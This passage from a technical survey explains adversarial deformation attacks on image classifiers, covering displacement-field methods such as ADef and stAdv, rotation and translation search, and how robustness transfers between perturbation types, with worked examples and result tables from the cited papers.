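If every pixel has the displacement (1, 0), each one takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and the whole picture moves one pixel to the left. Rotations and translations are special cases in which a few numbers determine every pixel's displacement.

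Most displacements are fractions of a pixel, so the displaced position falls between pixels. Both attacks then use bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Each pixel's weight is (1 − its horizontal distance) × (1 − its vertical distance). Suppose the pixel in column 10, row 5 has the displacement (0.3, −0.4). Its new value comes from position (10.3, 4.6), and the weights are:

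- column 10, row 4: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- column 11, row 4: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- column 10, row 5: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- column 11, row 5: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

If column 10 is black (0) and column 11 is white (1), the new value is 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30. Interpolation makes this value change gradually with the displacement, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. The interpolated value also always lies between existing pixel values, so a deformed picture never needs clipping to the valid range.

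### Two sizes for one change

Alaifari and colleagues measure a deformation by its largest displacement, the greatest distance in pixels between any pixel and the position from which it takes its value. One can also take the ℓp norm of the difference between the deformed and original images, as for an additive perturbation, but the two sizes can differ greatly.

There is no fixed conversion between pixels of displacement and units of brightness, because it depends on how sharp the image's edges are. For example, an image of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, could have a black left half and a white right half. Shifting everything by one pixel changes one column of 28 pixels from black to white or the reverse. This change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1.0, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 norm of √28, about 5.3. A common ℓ∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3, which would allow this edge to shift by only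 0.3 pixels. If the image instead went from black to white evenly over ten columns, in steps of 0.1, a one-pixel shift would have an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.1.

Additive perturbations can also produce images that no deformation of the original can. An attacker can add a faint pattern to an all-black picture, but deforming the picture leaves it all black.

### How ADef finds a displacement field

ADef adapts DeepFool, a 2015 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, takes the shortest step that would reach the decision boundary, and repeats this from the new point. ADef replaces DeepFool's additive perturbations with displacement fields.

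Let f be the classifier's score for some wrong label minus its score for the correct label. This score gap is negative as long as the correct label is ahead, and the attack has to raise it to zero. One round goes as follows:

1. Linearise. For small displacements, f rises by roughly the sum of α · τ over all pixels. Here τ is a pixel's displacement, and α is the rate at which f rises as the position from which the pixel takes its value moves. By the chain rule, α is the product of two rates: the change in f per unit of brightness at that pixel, and the change in the picture's brightness per pixel of movement at that place.
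2. Solve. The sum of α · τ has to equal −f, to cancel the gap. This is one equation with almost 180,000 unknowns for a 299 × 299 picture, so it has infinitely many solutions. ADef takes the least-squares solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements: τ = −f × α / Σ|α|².
3. Smooth. Run a Gaussian filter, which blends each value with its neighbours, over the field α to get Sα, and run it again to get S(Sα). Then use τ = −f × S(Sα) / Σ|Sα|².
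4. Deform the picture with this field and check the label. If it is still correct, start again from the deformed picture.

(In a real picture α is an arrow with a horizontal and a vertical part, and for colour pictures it sums the contributions of the three colours.)

In the linear approximation, the smoothed field still cancels the gap. Because the filter is symmetric, the sum of α · S(Sα) equals Σ|Sα|², which the denominator in step 3 divides out. A row of three pixels, in which content can only move left or right, gives a numerical example. Let f be −2, and let the filter replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

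| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in f per unit of brightness | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Change in brightness per pixel of movement | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| α, the product of the two | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Displacement without smoothing | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Displacement with smoothing | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Multiplying either row of displacements by α and summing gives 2, exactly enough to close the gap. But smoothing raises the largest displacement from 0.8 to 1.2 pixels, because it makes pixel 2 move with pixel 3. Pixel 2's movement lowers f, so pixel 3 has to move further to compensate.

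The table also shows why the displacements concentrate at edges. The score gap is most sensitive to the brightness of pixel 1, so an additive attack would change that pixel first. But the brightness around pixel 1 is constant, so moving it has no effect, and the unsmoothed field does not displace it. In a photograph, plain sky or a bare wall has similarly constant brightness, so most of the displacement falls on outlines and texture.

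The linear approximation holds only for small displacements, so ADef needs several rounds. If the rounds converge to a point on the decision boundary without crossing it, Alaifari and colleagues enlarge the total field by 10% on ImageNet and 20% on MNIST. In each round, they also reselect the target, using the wrong label that needs the smallest displacement. They select from all nine wrong labels on MNIST, but on ImageNet they consider only the label with the second-highest probability.

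ADef doesn't find the deformation with the smallest maximum displacement, which is the measure used to evaluate it, because least squares minimises the sum of squared displacements. In the three-pixel example, the displacements (0, −0.67, 0.67) also close the gap, and the largest is 0.67, compared with 0.8 for least squares. An attack that minimised the largest displacement directly could therefore succeed at tighter limits than ADef.

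### ADef's results

Alaifari and colleagues ran ADef on two small MNIST networks and on two standard ImageNet networks of the time, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. They counted an attack as successful if the label changed and the largest displacement was at most 3 pixels. They computed the displacement by adding up the fields from all rounds, which is a good approximation when there are few rounds. The two average sizes cover only the successful attacks.

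| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Mean largest displacement | Mean ℓ∞ change | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 98.99% | 99.85% | 1.20 pixels | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| MNIST-B | 98.91% | 99.51% | 1.08 pixels | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.56% | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.97% | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels | 0.19 | 4.2 |

Under these deformations, the two ImageNet networks have robust accuracies of about 0.8% and 0.2%. The mean ℓ∞ change of 0.20 is about 52/255, thirteen times RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255. An ℓ∞ test at that budget would therefore exclude a typical ADef image, even though the deformation moves its content by little more than half a pixel.

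The size of the change needed varies widely between pictures and between target labels, which the averages don't show. *Adversarial deformations for DNNs* (Alberti, 2019), a set of talk slides, shows a ptarmigan that is classified as a "partridge" after an ℓ∞ change of 0.027, about 7/255. A picture of a fig is classified as a "grocery store" after a largest displacement of 0.9 pixels and an ℓ∞ change of 0.30. Getting the same fig classified as a "gazelle", a label fixed in advance, takes a largest displacement of 2.6 pixels and an ℓ∞ change of 0.60.

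All four networks were undefended, and additive attacks break such networks about as reliably, so the high success rates don't show that deformations are more dangerous than added noise. Newer network designs are also vulnerable. In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report a 100% success rate for the attack of Xiao and colleagues on five undefended ImageNet networks, including two transformers, a design that became common in image classification only after 2020.

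### Smoothing and the 3-pixel limit

Alaifari and colleagues repeated the Inception-v3 experiment with Gaussian filters of different widths. The width is the filter's standard deviation in pixels, and zero means no smoothing.

| Filter width | Attack success rate | Mean largest displacement | Mean ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.12% | 0.53 pixels | 0.16 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 0.20 |
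| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 pixels | 0.26 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 pixels | 0.31 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 pixels | 0.37 |

Without smoothing, each pixel can move in the direction that raises the score gap most, even if its neighbours move the opposite way. A wide filter makes neighbouring pixels move together, so many of their contributions cancel. The attack then needs larger displacements, and more of its fields exceed 3 pixels. Displacement probably increases more steeply than the table shows, because the averages exclude the pictures that needed more than 3 pixels.

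Part of the fall from 99% to 68% comes from the choice of measure, so it does not necessarily mean that smooth deformations are a lesser threat. Alaifari and colleagues show a picture of a recreational vehicle for which the widest filter produces a field above the limit, so the attack counts as a failure. They note that the limit may be rather conservative for smooth fields, because these can move content by several pixels without making the picture look odd.

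With the ordinary filter width of 1, the exact limit has little effect on the success rate for undefended networks. Alaifari and colleagues plotted the distribution of the largest displacements, and on these networks most are well below 3 pixels. The average on Inception-v3 is 0.60 pixels, so at most 40% of the successful fields can reach 1.5 pixels. Halving the limit would therefore leave a success rate of at least 59%, and the plotted distribution suggests the loss would be much smaller than this bound allows. On some adversarially trained MNIST networks, many fields exceed 3 pixels, so the success rate depends heavily on the limit.

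A limit below one pixel does lower the success rate of another attack. The attack in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) moves only the colour information of a picture and leaves its brightness pattern in place. On CIFAR-10, it succeeds on 98.1% of images without a limit and on 88.8% when every horizontal and vertical displacement must stay below one pixel. On a set of ImageNet-like pictures, the rates are 96.1% and 86.8%.

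### A penalty in place of a limit

The attack of Xiao and colleagues, stAdv, uses the same kind of displacement field and the same interpolation, but it sets no maximum displacement. It minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

(highest score among the other labels − score of the target label, or zero if that is negative) + weight × roughness

The attacker chooses the target label in advance, and the first term reaches zero once that label's score equals the highest score among the other labels. The roughness adds up, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, the length of the difference between their displacements. If one pixel moves by (1, 0), the pair adds 0 when its neighbour also moves by (1, 0), √2 when the neighbour moves by (0, 1), and 2 when it moves by (−1, 0). Xiao and colleagues set the weight to 0.05 in their main experiments and minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation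 method that also estimates how the gradient changes.

ADef smooths each step after computing it, whereas stAdv weighs smoothness against success throughout the search. The success rates of stAdv were between 99.95% and 100% on three MNIST networks, and 99.56% and 98.84% on two CIFAR-10 networks. These rates are not directly comparable with those of ADef, because stAdv had no displacement limit but had to produce a specific wrong label.

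Xiao and colleagues also found that the displacements were usually larger near edges. In a picture of a mountain bike with other objects around it, nearly 90% of the displacement fell on the bike, whether the target class was a goldfish, a dog or a cat. Liu and colleagues later designed an attack that is allowed to move only the main object, which a separate program finds. If the attack fails, it enlarges the region. Its success rate was at least 99.86% on the five ImageNet networks, so movement in the background is almost never necessary.

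Blurring removes deformations less well than it removes added noise. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours restored the correct label for about 70% of pictures from the fast gradient sign method and about 80% from a strong minimum-norm attack. For stAdv on CIFAR-10, it restored the correct label for only 45% and 50% of pictures on the two networks. Blurring also does not protect against an attacker who knows about it. When Xiao and colleagues built the averaging into the network and attacked the combination, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

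### Do people notice?

Xiao and colleagues justified their penalty with a study of human perception. They showed 93 people an original ImageNet-like picture and its stAdv version side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. People chose the stAdv version in 47.01% of 2,740 answers, with a stated uncertainty of 1.96 points. If the two had looked equally realistic, people would have chosen the stAdv version 50% of the time.

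Two seconds is short, and a realistic picture can still differ visibly from the original. Aydin and colleagues removed the time limit and asked 77 people whether the second picture was the same as the first or slightly distorted. People answered "the same" for 50.51% of stAdv pictures, 77.53% of colour-only deformations and 87.01% of pictures that really were identical. They therefore called identical pictures distorted about one time in eight.

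Liu and colleagues gave more than 20 people 100 seconds per picture and let them zoom in. The participants recognised over 90% of the stAdv pictures as altered, compared with about 11% of the pictures from the team's own attack.

Both follow-up studies come from groups with a competing attack. The stAdv deformations also seem to have differed in strength between the two studies. LPIPS measures how differently a neural network's internal signals respond to two pictures, and is zero for identical ones. The stAdv pictures had an average LPIPS distance from the originals of 0.02 in Aydin and colleagues' ImageNet-like set and 0.16 in Liu and colleagues'. The values may not be fully comparable, since LPIPS depends on the network used, but a difference this large suggests that Liu and colleagues' participants saw much stronger deformations. The three studies support the claim that stAdv pictures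 look natural at a glance, but not the stronger claim that the deformations are imperceptible.

### What the largest displacement leaves out

The half-black, half-white picture shows how differently the measures can rank the same deformations. The values in the table are calculated as if the picture continued unchanged beyond its border, and each pair of neighbours counts once towards the roughness.

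| Displacement field | Largest displacement | Roughness | ℓ∞ change | ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Every pixel by 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Odd rows by 0.5, even rows by −0.5 | 0.5 | 756 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| One pixel inside the white half by 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The field in the last row has the largest displacement of the four, but it doesn't change the picture, because the pixel takes its new value from another white pixel. Different fields can thus produce the same picture, so, as Alaifari and colleagues point out, the size of the field is not a true distance between two pictures. One could define a distance as the size of the smallest field that produces the deformed picture. The figures for ADef are then upper limits on that distance, since they may include movement that has no effect.

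The zigzag in the third row has the smallest displacement but frays the edge, while a shift of the whole picture by 3 pixels leaves every shape intact. The roughness penalty is correctly higher for the zigzag than for the shift, but it would also be zero for a shift of 20 pixels. Rotating a 299 × 299 picture by one degree about its centre moves the corners by about 3.7 pixels, so ADef's limit on displacement would rule out a tilt that few people would notice.

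The effect of a displacement also depends on the image's resolution. Three pixels are 1% of the width of a 299-pixel image but almost 11% of the width of an MNIST digit, enough to alter the shape of a stroke. Alaifari and colleagues noticed that some deformed digits had features of the new label, such as a 4 whose top had curved until it looked more like a 9. The results in ADef's table are more comparable as percentages of image width. The mean largest displacement was 4.3% of the width for MNIST-A and 0.2% for Inception-v3, so the ImageNet network is far more sensitive than it appears when displacements are measured in pixels.

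LPIPS may be a better common scale than either pixels or ℓp norms. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares seven kinds of attack, including stAdv and additive attacks, each at three size limits. People saw an original and an altered picture for one second each and said whether they were the same. The share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance, while ℓp distances varied greatly between kinds of attack. That correlation is between averages over whole attacks, so LPIPS may still be wrong about a particular picture. LPIPS is also computed with a neural network, and attackers can exploit its errors.

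### Deformations with few control points

ADef and stAdv choose a displacement for every pixel and must separately keep the displacements of neighbouring pixels similar. Some recent attacks instead move a small number of control points and use a spline to spread their movement smoothly over the rest of the image. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the control points, so the search works as before but with far fewer unknowns.

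*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) deforms radar images of ten types of military vehicle using nine control points, one at the centre of each cell in a 3 × 3 grid. A thin-plate spline, the mapping that bends least while moving every control point to its new place, determines the whole field from the 18 numbers that give the points' displacements. The central point, where the vehicle is, has a tight displacement limit. The eight points around it have a looser one, which suits radar classifiers because they rely heavily on the background. The attack's success rate averaged 78.62% across eight undefended networks, against 74.11% for the best of the eight attacks in the comparison. Looser limits raised the success rate but made the changes more visible.

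The lead over additive attacks calls for caution because PGD reached only 72.95% in this test. That is a low rate against undefended networks and suggests a tight budget or weak settings. The deformations were also clearly visible. Their average structural similarity to the originals was 0.57, where identical pictures score 1, although this was the highest of the nine attacks.

Thin-plate splines can also help in attacks that add perturbations. The attacker computes gradients on warped copies of a picture so that the perturbation works on other networks too. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds splines less useful for this than changes of perspective. Splines have a success rate below 75% at their best setting, compared with 80.7% for changes of perspective. The paper attributes this to splines bending straight lines and distorting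 the structure of objects, which makes the gradients unreliable.

The most elaborate of these methods, *AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026), deforms three-dimensional skull scans until classifiers change their answer from male to female or the reverse, to help plan facial surgery for transgender patients. A spline with a 32 × 32 × 32 grid of control points defines the deformation field, and two penalties discourage abrupt changes and bending in it. Optimising against six classifiers at once also flipped the label on two other classifiers for every skull in the test set, while optimising against a single classifier flipped about 71%. Without the spline and the penalties, the result was a noise-like pattern with no anatomical meaning.

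Friedrich and colleagues also asked 11 people to judge the sex of real and deformed skulls. The participants were right about 81% of the real skulls and named the intended new sex for 63% of the deformed ones. A deformation that is smooth enough and large enough can change what people see as well as the classifier's answer. The surgeons want this, but it would be a problem in a robustness test because the classifier's new answer may no longer be an error.

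## Why does gradient search miss harmful rotations and translations?

Rotating a picture and then shifting it takes only three numbers, an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. If the centre of the picture is the point (0, 0), content at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

An attacker only has to choose a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and an angle, so they can try nearly every option. Five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles make 775 combinations. Such a search is impossible for pixel noise. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture could only rise or fall by one fixed amount, there would be 2^3072 combinations, a number with 925 digits.

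Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared three ways of searching for harmful rotations and translations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Black pixels filled the areas left empty.

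- Grid search tries all 775 combinations and succeeds if any of them produces a wrong label.
- Worst-of-k tries k random combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Here k was ten.
- Gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 steps of PGD on the three parameters, each step 1% of a parameter's range.

These are the accuracies of networks with ordinary training:

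| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered pictures) | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the implied attack success rates are at least 32% for gradient search, at least 78% for ten random tries and 97% for the grid. The first two are lower bounds because neither search has to include the unaltered picture, so a picture that the network first got wrong can count as correct if a rotation happens to fix the error. Gradient search was the weakest, although it needs about 400 passes through the network per picture (one forward and one backward for each step), compared with ten for the random tries.

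Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did, and combining the two lowered it more than either alone. On CIFAR-10, a grid search over shifts alone left 66.2% accuracy, while a grid search over rotations alone left 24.7%.

### Why the search stalls

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and horizontal shift for a few images from each dataset. The plots show many low local maxima, where a gradient search stops because every small step lowers the loss. The MNIST plots have fewer such maxima but also have large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction.

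An invented example with one parameter shows the effect. A classifier with two labels has these losses on a rotated picture, with straight lines between the values:

| Angle | −30° | −20° | −10° | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The label is wrong when the loss exceeds 0.69, because confidence in the correct label is then below 50%, and this happens only between about −25° and −16°. Gradient search reaches these angles if it starts between −30° and −10°, which is a third of the full range. From any other start, it climbs to 10° or 30° and stops with the label still correct. A single random angle succeeds only 14% of the time, but ten random angles succeed with probability 1 − 0.86^10, or about 78%. A grid with steps of 2° always succeeds.

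If a share p of the allowed combinations of rotation and translation is harmful, k random tries succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For about a tenth of the MNIST pictures that the network classified correctly, at least a fifth of the combinations on the grid were harmful, so ten random tries would succeed at least 89% of the time. Most pictures had far fewer harmful combinations. If only 1% are harmful, ten tries succeed less than 10% of the time, which is why the grid finds so many more errors.

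The loss is uneven because different content passes under each pixel as the picture turns. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) follow one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign, which goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns by 10°. Bilinear interpolation uses only the four surrounding pixels, so the gradient reflects brightness changes within about a pixel, but a 30° rotation moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture by more than 11 pixels.

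Gradient search works well for dense displacement fields, which have thousands of parameters. When one direction stops raising the loss, another usually still does. A rotation and translation together have only three parameters, so the search has few ways to escape a poor local maximum. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that this is why local maxima are such an obstacle here.

Local maxima may not be the only reason gradient search fails; the attack may also have been badly tuned. Climbing from a random start should raise the loss, yet the model was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 under gradient search than under a single random combination of rotation and translation. More random starts would help, but two already require more passes than the whole grid search.

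*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tested the version of PGD in AutoAttack, a gradient method that sets its own step size. The target was a network that finds the corners of a runway, from which a second program calculates the position of a landing aircraft. The method searched for the camera rotations and contrast changes that caused the largest position error. It often did worse than random sampling, so poor tuning of the step size is unlikely to be the main problem.

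### The same network with two verdicts

The choice of search can change whether a defence appears to work. Engstrom and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, a method known as data augmentation. The network's accuracy was 65.96% on clean pictures and 66.05% under gradient search. This implies that the attack's success rate was zero, compared with 17% against the network with ordinary training, so an evaluator who ran only gradient search would conclude that augmentation had solved the problem. Grid search lowered the augmented network's accuracy to 32.9%, so it succeeded on half of the pictures the network had classified correctly, compared with 59% for the ordinary network. Augmentation had helped a little, but it reduced clean accuracy by ten points.

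### How fine does the grid have to be?

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) call accuracy under the 775-point search "grid accuracy". It is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a harmful combination of rotation and translation may lie between two grid points. To see how much the grid missed, they repeated the search with 7,500 combinations (ten values per shift and 75 angles) for three training methods on each of three datasets. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points (from 70.4% to 68.3% on one CIFAR-10 network), and the ranking of the methods did not change on any dataset.

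That check covers only 32 × 32-pixel images, where neighbouring shifts in the coarse grid are 1.5 pixels apart. On ImageNet, the five shifts are 12 pixels apart, so the 31.4% in the table could be further above the true value.

Some networks are much more sensitive to shifts by a fraction of a pixel than to shifts by whole pixels. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested three versions of XCiT, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. They used two grids of 169 shifts each, one in whole-pixel steps up to 6 pixels and one in half-pixel steps up to 3 pixels.

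| Version of XCiT-Nano | Clean accuracy | Whole-pixel grid | Half-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| Adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

The adaptive-sampling version is designed to give the same answer after any whole-pixel shift. The first grid's success rate against it is therefore zero, while the second's is 8%, even though its largest shifts are half as long.

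The number of combinations in a fixed grid also grows quickly as parameters are added. With 31 values each, three parameters give 29,791 combinations and four give 923,521. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the range of parameters into regions and tests the centre of each, then splits the most promising regions into thirds and repeats. The search also splits large regions, so it can't get stuck around one peak. If there is a limit on how fast the network's output can change, the search eventually comes as close as desired to the worst case, but the number of steps needed can still grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

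On a ResNet-50 with 74% clean accuracy, Wang and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and a 10% change in size. Their search and a large grid search both lowered accuracy to 46%, and random tries lowered it to 49%. With shifts alone, their search lowered accuracy to 57% and the grid search to 59%, so the grid had missed some harmful shifts. They then ran their search on 18 ImageNet classifiers, including several transformers. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 65.6% for the most robust, a large BEiT, and from 80.2% to 34.6% for a Swin transformer.

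Formal verification can cover every point between the grid points. Durand and colleagues calculate limits on each pixel's value over a range of camera angles or positions, then check whether any picture within those limits could change the label. They found that some networks in a standard benchmark set had systematic weaknesses to camera movement. But a failed proof doesn't show that a harmful angle or position exists, because the limits also allow pictures that no camera movement would produce.

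### Black corners and lost content

Rotating a picture also pushes its corners out of view and leaves black triangles at the edges of the frame. The network might fail because part of the object is cut off or because the black areas affect its prediction, in which case the angle itself would matter less.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the first possibility by placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so that no content was lost, and training new networks on the padded pictures. Grid search still lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost content is not the main cause.

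For the second possibility, they filled the empty areas of CIFAR-10 pictures with a mirror image of the nearby content. A network with ordinary training had 8.1% grid accuracy with black filling and 5.4% with mirrored filling, so it did not need black corners to fail. For networks trained with augmentation, the filling mattered a great deal:

| Filling used in training | Grid accuracy, black filling | Grid accuracy, mirrored filling |
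|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.9% | 40.6% |
| Mirrored | 41.5% | 54.0% |
| Both, at random | 57.0% | 52.6% |

About 19 points of the first network's grid accuracy depend on filling the corners the same way in testing as in training. Reports of rotation robustness should therefore state how the evaluator filled the corners.

For shifts, an evaluator can avoid artificial borders altogether. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cut a window of 224 × 224 pixels out of a larger picture and moved the window, so that real content entered on one side as it left on the other. They used only pictures in which the object stayed fully visible. With a shift size of nine pixels, a random shift changed the label that DINOv2, a large vision transformer, gave to 4% of pictures, and the worst shift changed it for 16%. (These figures count every change of label, including changes on pictures that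 the network had already misclassified.)

Many earlier tests, and the two XCiT grids, used wrap-around shifts, in which content that leaves one side of the picture reappears on the other. Shifman and Weiss included a convolutional network that is immune to such shifts by design, but the worst realistic shift of the same size still changed its label on 12% of pictures.

### Training on the worst of ten

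Worst-of-k also works as a training method. For each training picture, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random combinations of rotation and translation, ran the network on all ten and trained it on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long. Grid search would take hundreds of times as long, and *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) also uses it only for testing.

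Another of the tested defences needs no retraining. The network classifies several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input and outputs the most frequent label.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | ImageNet clean | ImageNet grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-ten training | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
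| Worst-of-ten training and voting | 93.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% | 56.5% |

Worst-of-ten training was much better than augmentation on ImageNet, where it added 21 points of grid accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy. Voting is less dependable. It lowered grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8% on the MNIST network with ordinary training, and it makes the answer partly random, so two runs of the same test can disagree.

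Yang and colleagues improved on worst-of-ten training by adding a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the original and transformed pictures. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this raised grid accuracy from 71.2% to 77.5%. Drawing 20 combinations instead of ten made almost no difference.

Gradient search was useful in training. With one form of the penalty, replacing the ten random tries with five gradient steps raised grid accuracy from 77.3% to 78.9%. As an attack, the same kind of search was very weak, leaving one CIFAR-10 network with 89.9% accuracy, compared with 69.7% under the grid. This is probably because a training picture only has to be harder than average to be useful, whereas an attack has to find the rare combination of rotation and translation that causes an error.

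## Does robustness to additive perturbations carry over to deformations?

Adversarial training makes a network more robust to the kind of perturbation used in training. Some robustness to additive perturbations carries over to deformations, though how much depends on the kind of deformation and its size. In most experiments, training on deformations gives little protection against added noise.

Alaifari and colleagues ran an early test in 2018 with their two MNIST networks. They trained some copies on PGD's adversarial examples and others on ADef's, then attacked every copy with both methods. They limited PGD's perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3 and ADef's deformations to the usual 3 pixels.

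| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | PGD success rate | ADef success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | PGD | 98.36% | 5.81% | 6.67% |
| MNIST-A | ADef | 98.95% | 100% | 54.16% |
| MNIST-B | PGD | 98.74% | 5.84% | 20.35% |
| MNIST-B | ADef | 98.79% | 100% | 45.07% |

Before adversarial training, ADef succeeded on more than 99% of pictures. Training on PGD protected both networks against ADef better than training on ADef did, while training on ADef gave no protection against PGD. The protection against ADef can't come only from deformed pictures that lie within PGD's limit, because the largest change that ADef made to a pixel averaged about 0.75 on the undefended networks.

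ADef may simply be a poor method for adversarial training. It stops as soon as the label changes, so its images lie just past the decision boundary, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss for all of its steps. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of training on deformations instead of noise.

It also covers only two small networks, one dataset and one limit per attack, and 3 pixels is a large displacement on a 28-pixel digit. Alaifari and colleagues judge from the distribution of displacements that only one of the four networks, the PGD-trained MNIST-A, is truly robust to ADef. They write that the comparison needs repeating on ImageNet before it can be conclusive.

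### Transfer on larger pictures

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran a much larger cross-test on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained many copies of ResNet-50, each against one type of attack up to one maximum size, and attacked every copy with 32 attacks. These were five types at six or seven sizes each:

- additive perturbations in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms;
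- JPEG attacks, which change the numbers that a JPEG file stores for small blocks of the picture instead of changing pixels directly;
- elastic attacks, which deform the picture with a smoothed displacement field, much as stAdv and ADef do.

The elastic attack uses PGD to search for a displacement field. A Gaussian filter with a width of 3 pixels smooths the field before it deforms the image. The limit on displacement size applies before smoothing, so the displacements in the final image are usually smaller than the limit.

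Training against elastic attacks of size 4 or more generally raised accuracy under elastic attacks of those sizes, but lowered it under the other four attack types. This agrees with the MNIST result that robustness to deformations doesn't carry over to noise. Among the additive norms, ℓ2 was better to train against than ℓ∞, since it gave only slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy under every other type, including elastic.

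The elastic results are less certain than the others because the worst elastic deformations are harder to find. Kang and colleagues ran the elastic attack for 100 steps in testing, twice as many as for the other attacks, and still weren't confident that it found the worst ones.

### Attacks that the network has not seen

Developers rarely know which attacks their network will face. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) therefore presents ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that forbids training on the attacks it uses for testing. The latest version of the paper, from October 2023, has 19 attacks, eight of which form the core test. Two of the eight are the elastic and JPEG attacks. The other six add snow, wood grain, striped noise or coloured polygons, shift colours within horizontal bars, or make the picture blocky. In each case, PGD adjusts the numbers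 that control the effect.

The main score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks, each at a medium size. The table's ℓ∞ column gives accuracy under ordinary PGD at 4/255, which is not included in the average.

| Network | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | Elastic | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 17.9% | 6.1% |
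| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 attacks, size 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞ attacks, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 23.8% | 22.3% |
| Swin-base | Ordinary | 85.3% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 15.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | Ordinary | 86.3% | 0.0% | 42.5% | 17.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | Ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% | 27.7% |

(ConvNeXt is a convolutional design from 2022. "Ordinary" means without adversarial training.)

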